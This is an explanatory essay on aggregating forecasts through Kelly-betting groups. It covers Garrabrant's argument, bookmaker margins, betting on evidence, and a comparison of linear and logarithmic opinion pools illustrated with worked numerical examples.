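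The members together stake Σ Wᵢ pᵢ(s) on outcome s. By the definition of P, this equals W × P(s), which is what a single agent with wealth W and belief P would stake. The group and the single agent therefore collect the same total, W × P(s)/q(s), when s occurs. Member i's share of that total is Wᵢ pᵢ(s)/(W × P(s)), which is the posterior that the single agent gives to the hypothesis "member i is right". The group and the single agent therefore start the next round with the same wealth and the same average belief, so the argument applies to every round, even if the house changes its prices each time.

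Garrabrant also splits each member's bet into a part inside the group and a part with the house. In symbols, the factor by which the outcome multiplies member i's wealth is

pᵢ(s)/q(s) = [pᵢ(s)/P(s)] × [P(s)/q(s)].

The first bracket is the return on a bet against the other members at the group's own price. It moves money between members exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses. The second bracket is the return on the group's net bet with the house, which is the same for every member. After heads, the first bracket is 0.6/0.35, or 1.714, for Ada and 0.286 for Ben. This alone would give them 171.43 and 28.57, the same amounts as when they traded only with each other. The group lost its bet with the house, which multiplies both amounts by 0.7 and leaves 120 and 20.

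The same reasoning applies when the pool has other members. A merger doesn't change the total staked on each outcome, so it doesn't change the pool's prices or the other members' payouts. Splitting doesn't change them either, so Ada gains no influence by opening ten accounts of 10, though she would if each account had one vote.

The match also holds at whatever price trade settles. At any price m, the Kelly bettors together want W(P − m)/(m(1 − m)) claims on heads, and so does the merged agent. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) describes a similar result for certain groups of risk-averse traders, whose total demand for one security equals that of a single "super-agent" whose belief is the equilibrium price.

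All of this assumes that members take prices as given. If they account for their own effect on the price, merging two of them changes their bets.

### Members who put everything on the likelier side

Now suppose that all three bettors maximise expected wealth. At even odds, each bets everything on the outcome they consider more likely. Ada stakes 100 on heads and Ben 100 on tails, so their bets cancel, while Marge stakes 200 on tails. The group's bet therefore depends on whether Ada and Ben enter as two members or as one.

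Where the boundaries between members are drawn can also affect what a group concludes. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) compares markets with elections. Each trader has one unit of money and a private signal about which of two answers, A or B, is correct. If the traders maximise expected wealth, the price of A ends up above one half exactly when most of them think A is more likely, so the market gives the same answer as a simple majority vote. If they are Kelly bettors, the price of A is their average belief in A.

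In one example, five traders with one unit of money each give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The all-or-nothing market settles at 0.40 and favours B, while the Kelly market settles at 0.52 and favours A. Suppose the first two traders merge into one with two units of money and a belief of 0.6. Three of the five units in the all-or-nothing market now back A, so its price rises to 0.60 and it favours A, although no trader has new information. The Kelly price stays at 0.52.

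Under all-or-nothing betting, merging members can change the group's bet because the stake jumps from nothing to everything as a member's belief crosses the price. To rule this out for every merger, the fraction of wealth staked on heads must be a straight-line function of belief, since only then does the stake at the average belief equal the average of the stakes. If a member certain of an outcome also stakes everything on it, the only such line sets the fraction staked equal to the belief. With other straight lines, a merger can leave the first bet unchanged but alter later ones, as happens when every member bets half the Kelly amount.

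A group that is indifferent to the boundaries between its members loses some accuracy, at least when the members' signals are independent. Airiau and colleagues show that a decision based on the Kelly price amounts to a weighted vote, in which a trader who is right with probability r has weight 2r − 1. The most accurate weights are ln(r/(1 − r)). A trader who is right 90% of the time should therefore count 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, but counts only 4 times as much in a Kelly market.

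They propose a tax on payouts that corrects this as the tax rises. In the limit, the log-odds of the price, ln(m/(1 − m)), equal the average of the traders' log-odds. With beliefs of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the Kelly price is a tie at 0.5, while the limiting taxed price is 0.511, which correctly favours the better-informed trader. But if that trader and one of the others merge into an account of double the size with a belief of 0.6, the taxed price falls back to 0.5. A designer who wants the more accurate vote has to set a fixed list of members and defend it.

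### One person as many bettors

Garrabrant applies the same idea inside a single person. Before the flip, two possible future Adas have an interest in her decision, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Since Ada gives heads 60%, the first owns 60 of her 100 and the second owns 40. Each bets everything it owns on the outcome it will see. At even odds, the 40 on tails cancels 40 of the 60 on heads, leaving the Kelly bet of 20 on heads.

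The cancelling also works at uneven odds. A later essay, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, derives the general Kelly formula by letting the self with the larger stake pay the other not to bet. At the price of 0.35 for heads at which Ada and Ben traded, the tails-self's 40 would buy 61.54 claims on tails at 0.65 each. The same number of claims on heads would cost the heads-self 21.54. Together, the two sets of claims cost 61.54 and pay 61.54 whatever happens, so they are equivalent to cash. The heads-self has 38.46 left to bet, which is the net bet Ada made in that market.

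In these terms, maximising expected wealth means that the heads-self takes the tails-self's 40. One argument for this is that the heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist, so by Ada's estimate each unit does 1.5 times as much good with the heads-self as with the tails-self. Garrabrant's title refers to this outcome, in which the more probable view controls the whole budget.

The owners can also be hypotheses. Half of Marge's 200 belongs to the hypothesis that Ada is right and half to the hypothesis that Ben is, and wealth moves between them after each flip. If they bet only with each other, each hypothesis's share of the wealth is Marge's degree of belief in it, and the shares change according to Bayes' rule. Garrabrant suspects that many political conflicts, between people and perhaps within them, are fights over where to draw the boundaries between agents. Under majority rule, a bloc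 can put all its members' resources behind one side, which gives people a reason to fight over the boundaries that proportional betting removes.

Unlike Kelly's argument from long-run growth, Garrabrant's applies to a single bet. It assumes that a possible self, or a hypothesis, has a claim to a proportional share of the money. Someone who rejects that assumption can maximise expected wealth on a one-off bet without making an arithmetic error. A designer can leave the question open, because merging and splitting work as described whether or not the assumption is true.

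### Bargaining among possible selves

So far the selves have split the money, which works because anything one gains, weighted by its price, comes from the other. Suppose instead that the house pays only 95 cents in winnings for each dollar staked. If Ada's heads-self stakes 60 and her tails-self stakes 40, she ends with 117 after heads and 78 after tails. Betting on both sides now wastes money. Both selves can do better by betting less, but they then need a rule for sharing the gain.

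Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation. Each party's gain is the difference between what it gets under a deal and what it would get without one. The rule selects the deal that maximises the product of the gains, and if some parties count for more than others, each gain is first raised to the power of that party's weight. Ada's selves have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, care about money in direct proportion to its amount, and have no money if they fail to agree. They therefore maximise

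(money if heads)^0.6 × (money if tails)^0.4.

The logarithm of this product is 0.6 × log(money if heads) + 0.4 × log(money if tails), which is Ada's expected log wealth. Bargaining selves are therefore Kelly bettors, even if Ada does not value money logarithmically. In the 95-cent case they bet 17.89 on heads and nothing on tails, which leaves 117 after heads and 82.11 after tails. The heads-self gets the same amount as under the wasteful split, and the tails-self gets the entire gain.

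That lopsided division follows from assuming that the selves get no money if they fail to agree. If they instead fell back on the wasteful split of 117 and 78, the same rule would have Ada bet 20.36, which is more than the Kelly bet, and end with 119.34 after heads and 79.64 after tails. The division therefore depends on the fallback, which the bargaining rule does not determine. When prices sum to one, both fallbacks give the same result, because the proportional split wastes nothing and the selves have no gain to share.

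### Groups inside groups

If a member can be a group, its members can be groups too, so a builder needs to know whether the depth of nesting affects the result. Suppose A and B have equal wealth and bet with each other. A gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one under which the probability of heads is 0.8 and one under which it is 0.4. B assigns heads a probability of 0.5.

A bets its average belief of 0.6, so the price is 0.55. After heads, A's share of the wealth is 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 0.545, and B's is 0.455. The weights of A's two hypotheses, which were equal, become 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying these by A's share gives the two hypotheses joint weights of 0.364 and 0.182, and B's hypothesis has the remaining 0.455.

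The hypotheses can also form a single flat group with starting weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by that hypothesis's probability of heads gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum of 0.55 gives the same three final weights as before. Grouping the 0.4 hypothesis with B doesn't change these weights either. That pair starts with 0.75 of the wealth and an average belief of 0.467, and ends with 0.636 of the wealth, of which the 0.4 hypothesis holds 0.182 and B holds 0.455. The next price is 0.591 in every arrangement.

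The reason is that A's average belief cancels out. A hypothesis's share within A is multiplied by its probability and divided by A's average belief, while A's share of the whole is multiplied by A's average belief and divided by the price. The average belief at any further level would cancel in the same way.

For the cancellation to continue, A must keep its internal accounts up to date. If A went on betting 0.6 after the first head instead of moving to 0.667, a second head would leave it with 59.0% of the wealth instead of 61.5%. A joint account for two programs must therefore store each program's weight, or some equivalent record, as well as the total, so merging reduces the number of trades but not the memory required.

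Economists studied nesting earlier, in the theory of syndicates, which are groups that share risks. Some syndicates choose as one person would, with a group utility for money and group beliefs. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) considers two such syndicates and a pair of individuals, each with the utility and beliefs of one syndicate. It proves that if the pair also chooses as one person would, then so does the combined syndicate, with the same utility and beliefs as the pair.

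Nash bargaining between teams does not always give the same result as Nash bargaining among all their members. Suppose two teams bargain internally and then with each other, and let S and T be the products that each team maximises. If the teams' fallbacks are worth zero, they jointly maximise S × T, as one large team would. If their fallbacks are worth s and t, they maximise (S − s) × (T − t), which can lead to a different choice. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises this as an objection to the hope that bargaining works the same way at every scale. Bettors who share one currency and have fallbacks worth zero avoid the problem, but groups whose members want different things may not.

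### What a bookmaker's margin does

The proof that Marge can replace Ada and Ben assumes prices that sum to one. A house that pays 95 cents profit per dollar staked on a winning bet charges 1/1.95, or about 0.513, for a $1 claim on either side, so its prices sum to 1.026. The table shows what happens when Ada, Ben and Marge each bet separately with this house.

| | Net bet | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
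|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 17.89 on heads | 117.00 | 82.11 |
| Ben | 79.47 on tails | 20.53 | 175.50 |
| Ada and Ben together | 61.58 on tails | 137.53 | 257.61 |
| Marge | 56.32 on tails | 143.68 | 253.50 |

After heads, Ada has 5.7 times as much as Ben instead of 6. Marge has 6.16 more than the pair. The pair's larger net bet on tails accounts for 5.26 of that gap, and the other 0.89 is the margin that Ada and Ben paid on the 17.89 they staked against each other.

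*Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) helps explain where the distortion comes from. Cash pays out whatever happens, so holding c in cash is equivalent to staking c × q on each outcome with price q. A Kelly bettor facing a margin keeps some cash, then adds bets on the favoured outcomes until the total stake on each, counting the cash, equals the bettor's probability for it as a share of wealth. On the other outcomes, the cash alone is equivalent to a stake at least that large, and often larger. Ben keeps 20.53 in cash, which is equivalent to staking 10.5% of his wealth on heads, although he gives heads a probability of only 10%. After heads, he therefore has the same wealth as if he had given it a probability of 10.5%.

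When two members back opposite sides of a two-outcome bet at equal prices, the winner's lead is multiplied by the Bayesian factor times (1 − q)/q. Here (1 − q)/q is 0.95, so a Bayesian factor of 6 becomes 5.7. Tails shifts the error the other way, so after h heads and t tails, Ada's lead over Ben is the Bayesian lead multiplied by 0.95^(h − t). The error disappears when h = t and grows as the run becomes more lopsided, which is when the group has the most to learn.

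Members who back the same side can merge freely, because each one's net bet is (p − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth, a linear function of belief. The ratio of their wealth follows Bayes' rule whichever way the coin lands. A member whose belief lies between 0.487 and 0.513 doesn't bet, so its wealth stays the same.

With more outcomes, the best stakes are harder to guess. Long's procedure ranks the outcomes from highest to lowest by probability divided by price. It adds them to the bet one at a time, recomputing the best fraction of wealth to keep in cash after each, and stops when the next ratio is no higher than that fraction. Suppose a bettor with wealth of 100 has beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and faces prices of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The bettor stakes 18 on the first outcome and 2 on the second, and keeps 80. The second claim costs more than the bettor thinks it is worth, but it pays off in a case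 where the first bet loses. An auditor who assumes that members only buy claims they consider underpriced would misread this bettor's beliefs.

### Trading inside the group first

The remedy is to let members bet with each other free of charge and send only the net bet to the house. Garrabrant mentions this in passing, and the numerical example of Ada and Ben illustrates it.

Ben wants more claims on tails than Ada will sell him, so he still buys some from the house at 0.513. He won't pay Ada more than that, and she has no reason to accept less. Since a claim on heads and a claim on tails together pay 1, the internal price of heads is 1 − 0.513 = 0.487. Prices inside the group now sum to 1, so the earlier proof applies.

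At these prices Ada bets 22 on heads instead of 17.89, because heads is cheaper than at the house. Ben bets the same 79.47 on tails as before, but 23.16 of it now goes to Ada and 56.32 to the house. The group's outside bet is the same as Marge's. After heads, Ada has 123.16 and Ben has 20.53, a ratio of six to one and a total of 143.68. After tails, Ada has 78 and Ben has 175.50. In both cases, their wealth is in the Bayesian ratio and their total equals Marge's.

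Ben's results are the same with or without internal trade, so the whole benefit goes to Ada, who would otherwise have paid the house to bet against her own group. If the members are meant to share the saving, the designer has to transfer money between them separately, and any transfer not proportional to their wealth will change the weights.

When a house charges q for each side of a two-outcome bet, the group's internal price of heads depends on its average belief in heads. If that average lies between 1 − q and q, the price equals the average and the group bets nothing with the house. If the average is higher, the price is q, and if it is lower, the price is 1 − q. The internal price therefore differs from the average belief whenever the group bets with the house, so anyone who wants the group's forecast should compute the average directly.

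Beuoy avoids the problem by having the forecasting models trade only with one another, at prices that balance their bets. Beuoy contrasts this with an evaluation of 2024 US election models by Sethi and colleagues, which used prices from Polymarket, an outside prediction market. Outside prices are harmless here if they sum to one and the models pay no fees.

### How much margin a group is likely to meet

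*Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025) reports that the prices in two-outcome UK football betting markets typically sum to less than 1.1. The table shows the rule for opposite bets applied to Ada and Ben, with the house charging the same price on each side.

| Sum of the two prices | Ada's lead over Ben after one head | Lead after five heads in a row, as a share of the Bayesian lead |
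|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.00 to 1 | 100% |
| 1.02 | 5.76 to 1 | 82% |
| 1.05 | 5.43 to 1 | 61% |
| 1.10 | 4.91 to 1 | 37% |

A small margin on each bet can therefore distort the weights badly over a short run. The members in this example keep their ranking, because the Bayesian lead after five heads is 7,776 to 1 and 37% of that is still a large lead. The ranking is more at risk when members' probabilities are close. If one gives heads 0.55 and the other 0.45, a head should put the first ahead by 1.22 to 1. With prices summing to 1.10, neither would bet, so their weights would not change.

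Bookmakers earn their margin from disagreement. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) models a bookmaker setting prices for Kelly bettors to maximise expected profit. If the prices must sum to one and the bookmaker shares the bettors' average belief, the best price is that average, and the expected profit is zero. For Ada and Ben, that price is 0.35, where their bets balance.

If the bookmaker raises both prices in proportion until they sum to 1.026, the price is 0.359 for heads and 0.667 for tails. The bookmaker then collects 2.86 from Ada and Ben if the coin lands heads and 2.60 if it lands tails. Two bettors who both put the chance of heads at 35% would not bet, so they would pay the bookmaker nothing. Ada and Ben would also pay the bookmaker nothing if they traded with each other first, because their average belief falls in the range where the group has no reason to bet with the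 bookmaker.

*Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* studies how large a margin a bookmaker needs to guarantee a gain, whatever the bets and outcomes, when taking one unit of bets each round. The margin shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even for events with many possible outcomes. A designer who acts as bookmaker for a group of programs can set the margin to zero from the start.

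## Making members bet on the evidence as well as on the final question

In the examples so far, the members bet on the same coin flips they used as evidence, so every observation moved money between them. In many real questions, the evidence is separate from what people bet on. For example, people who bet on whether it will rain this evening watch the barometer in the meantime. If nobody has bet on the barometer, a fall in its reading changes their beliefs but not their wealth.

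Suppose A and B have equal wealth. A thinks there is an 80% chance that the barometer will fall by noon, and a 90% chance of rain if it does. B puts these chances at 20% and 10%. In the average of their distributions, a fall has probability 0.5, and a fall followed by rain has probability ½ × 0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37. Before noon, the group's probability of rain given a fall is therefore 0.37/0.5 = 0.74.

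The barometer falls, and the members then bet on rain.

| | Members bet on the barometer | Members did not |
|---|---|---|
| A's share after the fall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Price of rain | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| A's share if it then rains | 0.973 | 0.90 |
| A's share if it stays dry | 0.308 | 0.10 |

A gave the barometer's fall four times the probability that B did. If they don't bet on the barometer, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is a quarter of what it would have been with that bet, and no later round makes up the difference. After rain, A leads by 9 to 1 instead of 36 to 1.

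Let wᵢ be member i's starting share of the wealth, eᵢ the probability it gave the evidence, and hᵢ its probability for the final outcome given the evidence. With a bet on the evidence the price is Σ wᵢeᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢeᵢ, and without one it is Σ wᵢhᵢ. The difference is the price error, and it equals the wealth-weighted covariance of e and h across members, divided by the group's probability for the evidence. In this example it is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. If every member gave the evidence the same probability, the covariance is zero and leaving out the bet on the evidence doesn't change the price.

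The bound on log loss still holds for the questions the group settles, because members can base their forecasts on anything they have seen without invalidating the proof. A group that bets only on rain is still a Bayesian over its members' forecasts of rain, taking the barometer reading as given. A designer who wants nothing else may accept the slower learning, but one who also quotes prices that depend on the barometer can be made to lose money whatever happens.

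### How an outsider profits

Suppose the group's operator quotes prices from the average of A's and B's distributions but never changes the weights on A and B. Before noon, the operator offers even odds on the barometer falling and a price of 0.74 for rain conditional on a fall. If the barometer doesn't fall, the conditional bet is void and both sides get their money back. If it does fall, the operator then quotes 0.5 for rain.

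An outsider charges the group 74 for a claim that pays 100 if it rains, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if the barometer doesn't fall. The outsider also bets the group 12 at even odds that the barometer won't fall. If it falls, the outsider loses the 12 but buys the claim back for 50, which leaves a profit of 12. If it doesn't fall, the outsider refunds the 74 and wins the 12, so the group loses 12 either way.

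Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, give a similar example about the board of a company called Acme. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, while the other half reverses these figures. Every member considers the success of one factory independent of the success of the other. The board averages its members' probabilities with equal weights.

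A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board give this a 5/9 chance, so the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails, and the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. The broker would have made a matching offer if the anvil factory had succeeded. Under its rule, the board would have had to accept the bets even if she had announced her plan.

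If the two halves had bet on the anvils, the half that gave failure a 2/3 chance would now hold two thirds of the weight. The board would then give the balloon factory a 4/9 chance of failing, value the second bet at about $16,400, and refuse to pay $18,000 for it.

A pooling rule commutes with conditioning if the group reaches the same probabilities whether its members update and then pool, or pool and then update. Russell and colleagues prove that an average with fixed weights does this for all possible beliefs only if one member has all the weight. Betting on the evidence makes the average commute by multiplying each member's weight wᵢ by eᵢ, the probability that member gave the evidence, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If hᵢ is the member's updated probability for the hypothesis, the new average is Σ wᵢeᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢeᵢ, which is exactly the conditional probability of the original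 mixture.

### Adding the missing bets

The simplest way to add the missing bet is to have members bet on the barometer reading in a separate round, before anyone sees the reading. They then bet on rain with the wealth they hold after that round is settled. With ten yes-or-no signals before a yes-or-no question, this takes eleven rounds of two outcomes each.

Alternatively, members can bet once on every combination of barometer and weather. In A and B's pool, a claim on "falls, then rain" costs 0.37 and one on "falls, then dry" costs 0.13. A's stakes buy 97.3% of the first and 30.8% of the second. When the barometer falls, the claims that it wouldn't fall become worthless, and the other two are worth 0.74 and 0.26. A's claims are then worth 0.8 of the total, and neither member wants to trade again. With the ten signals and the final question, however, members would have to bet on 2,048 combinations.

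Both methods need an agreed list of possible signals, exactly one of which must occur, and a forecast of the signal from each member. A program trained to predict rain from a barometer reading may not forecast the reading itself. The designer can assign the same forecast to all such members. Betting on the reading then leaves their wealth relative to each other unchanged, but can still shift wealth between them and members that make their own forecasts.

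If only one member can read the barometer, the operator should collect stakes before that member looks. Otherwise that member will win the others' money.

### A pool whose weights can stay fixed

A designer may prefer a formula that needs no accounts. In statistics and philosophy, opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one set. The main alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool, which raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they sum to one across all outcomes. Markets also produce the logarithmic pool when their traders have a certain attitude to risk.

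With equal weights, A and B's logarithmic pool gives "falls, then rain" and "falls, then dry" the same value before rescaling, since √(0.72 × 0.02) = √(0.08 × 0.18) = 0.12. Before noon, the pool's probability of rain given a fall is therefore 0.5. After the fall, the members' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also pool to 0.5, so the outsider's trick no longer works.

Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit Madansky (1964) with the term "externally Bayesian" for this property. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling before updating gives the same group posterior as updating before pooling. The definition assumes that members agree on the likelihood L(s), the probability of the data if s is the true outcome.

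The proof for the logarithmic pool is short. Updating replaces each member's pᵢ(s) with L(s)pᵢ(s)/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one. Pooling the updated beliefs gives, before rescaling,

Π [L(s)pᵢ(s)/Zᵢ]^wᵢ = L(s)^(Σwᵢ) × Π pᵢ(s)^wᵢ ÷ Π Zᵢ^wᵢ.

The last factor is the same for every outcome, so rescaling removes it. If the weights sum to one, the remaining expression is L(s) times the original pool, which is Bayes' rule applied to the group.

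Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain regularity conditions, no other formula has the property. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes a version of the theorem for rules in which the group's probability for an outcome depends, apart from rescaling, only on that outcome and the members' probabilities for it.

The right weights depend on who learns the evidence. Suppose two members both give rain 50%, and some evidence favours rain by 4 to 1. If both learn it, each moves to 80%, and so does a logarithmic pool with weights of one half. Weights of one would count the evidence twice and give 94%. If only one member learns it, weights of one half give 67%, and weights of one give the correct 80%.

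Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) turns this into theorems for evidence that the group has no probabilities for, such as a radio forecast when the group assigns probabilities only to the weather. Under two mild conditions, a rule needs geometric weights that sum to one to handle evidence that everyone learns, and weights that each equal one to handle evidence that only one member learns, so no such rule handles both. The conflict disappears if the group's list of possibilities includes the evidence, as A and B's combinations do. Each combination then gives the evidence a likelihood of 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so any positive weights work.

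With fixed weights, however, the group learns nothing about which member forecasts better. A predicted the barometer much better than B but still has half the weight. If a designer adjusts the weights of a logarithmic pool for track record, the pool is no longer externally Bayesian.

This loss can become large over many flips. Suppose heads has a 60% chance, as Ada believes, and Ben keeps saying 10%. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of their forecasts gives heads 29% on every flip. Its log loss exceeds Ada's by about 0.21 nats per flip on average, or 21 nats over 100 flips. The betting group's total log loss cannot exceed Ada's by more than 0.69 nats, however many flips there are.

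### Grouping outcomes changes the logarithmic pool

Suppose two forecasters both give dry weather a 50% chance. One divides the rest into 49% rain and 1% snow, and the other into 1% rain and 49% snow. Their linear pool gives dry weather 50%. With a logarithmic pool, whoever lists the outcomes can change the forecast. The pool gives dry weather 50% if the question is "dry or wet?" but 78% if the question lists rain and snow separately. The geometric averages for rain and snow are low because the forecasters disagree about them, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% raises the probability of dry weather.

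Mennen gives a milder example in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Three experts each give 50% to a different one of the outcomes A, B and C, and 25% to each of the other two. Their logarithmic pool gives A 32.5% if the question is only whether A will happen, but one third if the question lists all three outcomes.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* replies that the mistake is merging B and C before pooling. How strongly evidence counts against "B or C" depends on the relative probabilities of B and C, so an expert's opinion on three outcomes can't be objectively summarized as an opinion on two. Mennen answers in the discussion that a forecast for A shouldn't rise predictably just because someone also asks about B and C. The paper explains where the discrepancy comes from, but the operator still has to choose a list of outcomes.

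According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula for combining probabilities is both externally Bayesian and unaffected by grouping outcomes. Russell and colleagues state a similar result with an exception for dictatorships, where the group adopts one member's beliefs. Their theorem covers rules that take only the members' current probabilities as input. A betting group also uses members' wealth, which depends on their past forecasts. Its prices at any moment are a linear pool, so grouping outcomes doesn't change them. If members also bet on the evidence, the prices follow Bayes' rule too. The group then has both properties, but it must keep accounts and run the extra bets.

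### The case for each pool

Dietrich thinks averaging is unacceptable because it doesn't commute with conditioning. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek were less concerned, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. That argument works for a survey of opinion, but it doesn't help Acme, whose money is at stake.

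Mennen argues that linear pooling is right when one member has the correct model and nobody knows which. Reading wealth shares as posteriors rests on the same assumption. Mennen adds that a single unreliable member can move an average of probabilities only by a limited amount, but can pull a logarithmic pool almost to zero by assigning an absurdly small probability.

For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds. If the members began with a common prior, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the pool as the posterior of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the members' evidence on average. It then raises the question of why anyone should average the evidence. Mennen points out that if two people start at 50% and independent evidence takes each of them to 25%, the evidence should be added. Adding it gives 10%, whereas both pools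 give 25%.

In reply to Mennen, one critic reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and averages of log-odds beat averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. Another simulated calibrated experts who see the same developing story at different, unknown times. Averaging log-odds did better in the simulation because it gives more influence to extreme forecasts, which tend to come from experts who looked later and know more.

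A third describes ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100. A betting group would start at the same bad price, but bets on 50 losing tickets would cut the tenth person's wealth, relative to each of the others', to about half a percent of its starting level.

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys pooling rules and concludes that no single rule suits every purpose. For a builder, the choice depends mainly on what the members are. If they are competing models, one of which may be right, the builder needs a mixture that updates its weights according to how well each model predicts. The logarithmic pool is more attractive when members have interpreted much the same evidence differently and have no track record.

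### Composing agents with the logarithmic pool

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) use the logarithmic pool to describe how an agent could consist of smaller ones. They choose it partly because a neural network combines its parts this way when it adds up scores for each outcome and then converts the totals into probabilities. In their theory, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes that represents both its goals and its predictions. Its welfare when an outcome occurs is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. A member benefits from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own.

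With two possible outcomes, two members who disagree can't both benefit. The pool lies between their beliefs, so the member with the lower probability for the first outcome sees that probability rise, and gains only if it was already above 50%. The other member sees its probability fall, and gains only if it started below 50%. These conditions can't both hold, because the other member started with the higher probability.

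With three outcomes, both members can benefit. Suppose each gives the first outcome 90%, but one gives the second and third outcomes 8% and 2%, while the other gives them 2% and 8%. The logarithmic pool gives the first outcome 91.8% and the others 4.1% each. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Under the linear pool, it falls to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They compare the linear pool to choosing a dictator at random. A logarithmic pool instead gives each member with positive weight a veto, because any outcome that such a member considers impossible gets probability zero.

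Members can also be split and merged in a logarithmic pool. Replacing a member with several subagents doesn't change the pool if their weights sum to the member's weight and the logarithmic pool of their beliefs equals the member's beliefs. But a member can benefit from joining a group while one of the member's subagents loses.

The welfare comparison assumes that the group's distribution determines what happens, as it might for a group that acts, so these results don't show that the logarithmic pool forecasts better. A forecaster who trusts their own probabilities and can't influence the outcome expects any different distribution to have a worse log score.

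### Forecasts that move before the outcome is known

Sometimes nobody can list the signals in advance. During a basketball game, a forecaster may react to injuries, fouls and tactics as well as the score. Beuoy's re-trading method suits such cases, because the forecasters bet only on the final result.

Let the group's total wealth be 1, and let w(s) be the wealth a member will have if outcome s occurs, counting all its existing bets. The procedure is:

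1. Start each member with cash and no bets, so that w(s) is the same for every outcome.
2. When forecasts change, find new prices m(s) at which all the bets balance.
3. Value each member's position at those prices: V = Σ m(s)w(s). This is its current credibility.
4. Let each member bet again as a Kelly bettor with wealth V, so that its new position is V × p(s)/m(s).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result is known, then pay out. In a series of games, carry the final wealth into the next one.

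The new prices are the average of the members' forecasts weighted by V, but V depends on the prices. With two outcomes, Beuoy's formula solves for both together. If member i will have wealth cᵢ if the event doesn't occur and cᵢ + dᵢ if it does, the price is Σ pᵢcᵢ / (1 − Σ pᵢdᵢ). With more outcomes, the solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, similar to the one Google's PageRank uses to rank web pages.

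The method assumes that there are no fees, that members take prices as given and that all of them trade at every update. It sizes each bet as if the member would hold it to the end, although everyone will trade again. Above all, it treats the revised consensus as the right value for old bets. When the price of an event moves from m to m′, a member that gave the event probability p has its share multiplied by

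m′ × p/m + (1 − m′) × (1 − p)/(1 − m).

The terms p/m and (1 − p)/(1 − m) are the Bayesian factors for the two possible results. So the new share is the average of the two posteriors the member could end up with, weighted by the new price. A signal affects the shares only by moving the price.

In the rain example, suppose A and B both give rain a 10% chance if the barometer doesn't fall. A starts with a 74% chance of rain and B with 10%, and they trade at 0.42. After the barometer falls, Beuoy's method gives a price of 0.59 and raises A's share of the wealth from 0.5 to 0.61, which is an improvement but still short of the Bayesian 0.8.

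Now suppose they both give rain 50% if the barometer doesn't fall. A starts at 82% for rain and B at 42%, and they trade at 0.62. After the barometer falls, the price drops to 0.44 and A's share of wealth to 0.42, even though A predicted the barometer far better. A had bet on rain, so A lost money when B's large change of mind pulled the price down. Betting on the signals is therefore better when they can be listed, with re-trading as a fallback for signals that nobody can list.

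Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game, like volleyball, won by the first side with at least 100 points and a two-point lead. In the earlier comparison, where average log loss did better, the true chance of winning each point was 53% and the rival model assumed 50%. When the two values were swapped, betting identified the correct model in 55.1% of games and log loss in 49.9%. Across both cases, betting averages 65.7% and log loss 65.2%. Even a Bayesian who bet on every point would average only about 66%, because one game contains too little information to separate the models reliably.

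The method did much better when the competing model's estimate of the chance of winning a point drifted at random. In that case, betting identified the correct model 74.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for log loss.

Carrying wealth from game to game also helped. Beuoy tried 110 pairs of correct and incorrect models, with point probabilities from 45% to 55%, and ran each pair 1,000 times. The table counts the pairs for which betting was more accurate and the pairs for which the better of log loss and Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) was more accurate.

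| Games played | Betting more accurate | Tie | Log loss or Brier score more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 46 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 11 |
| 25 | 76 | 31 | 3 |
| 50 | 61 | 47 | 2 |

Shares move slowly within a game. When the true point probability was 50% and a rival model used 53%, the correct model's average share was 52.1% after 100 points. If the models had bet on each point, that average would have been about 54%.

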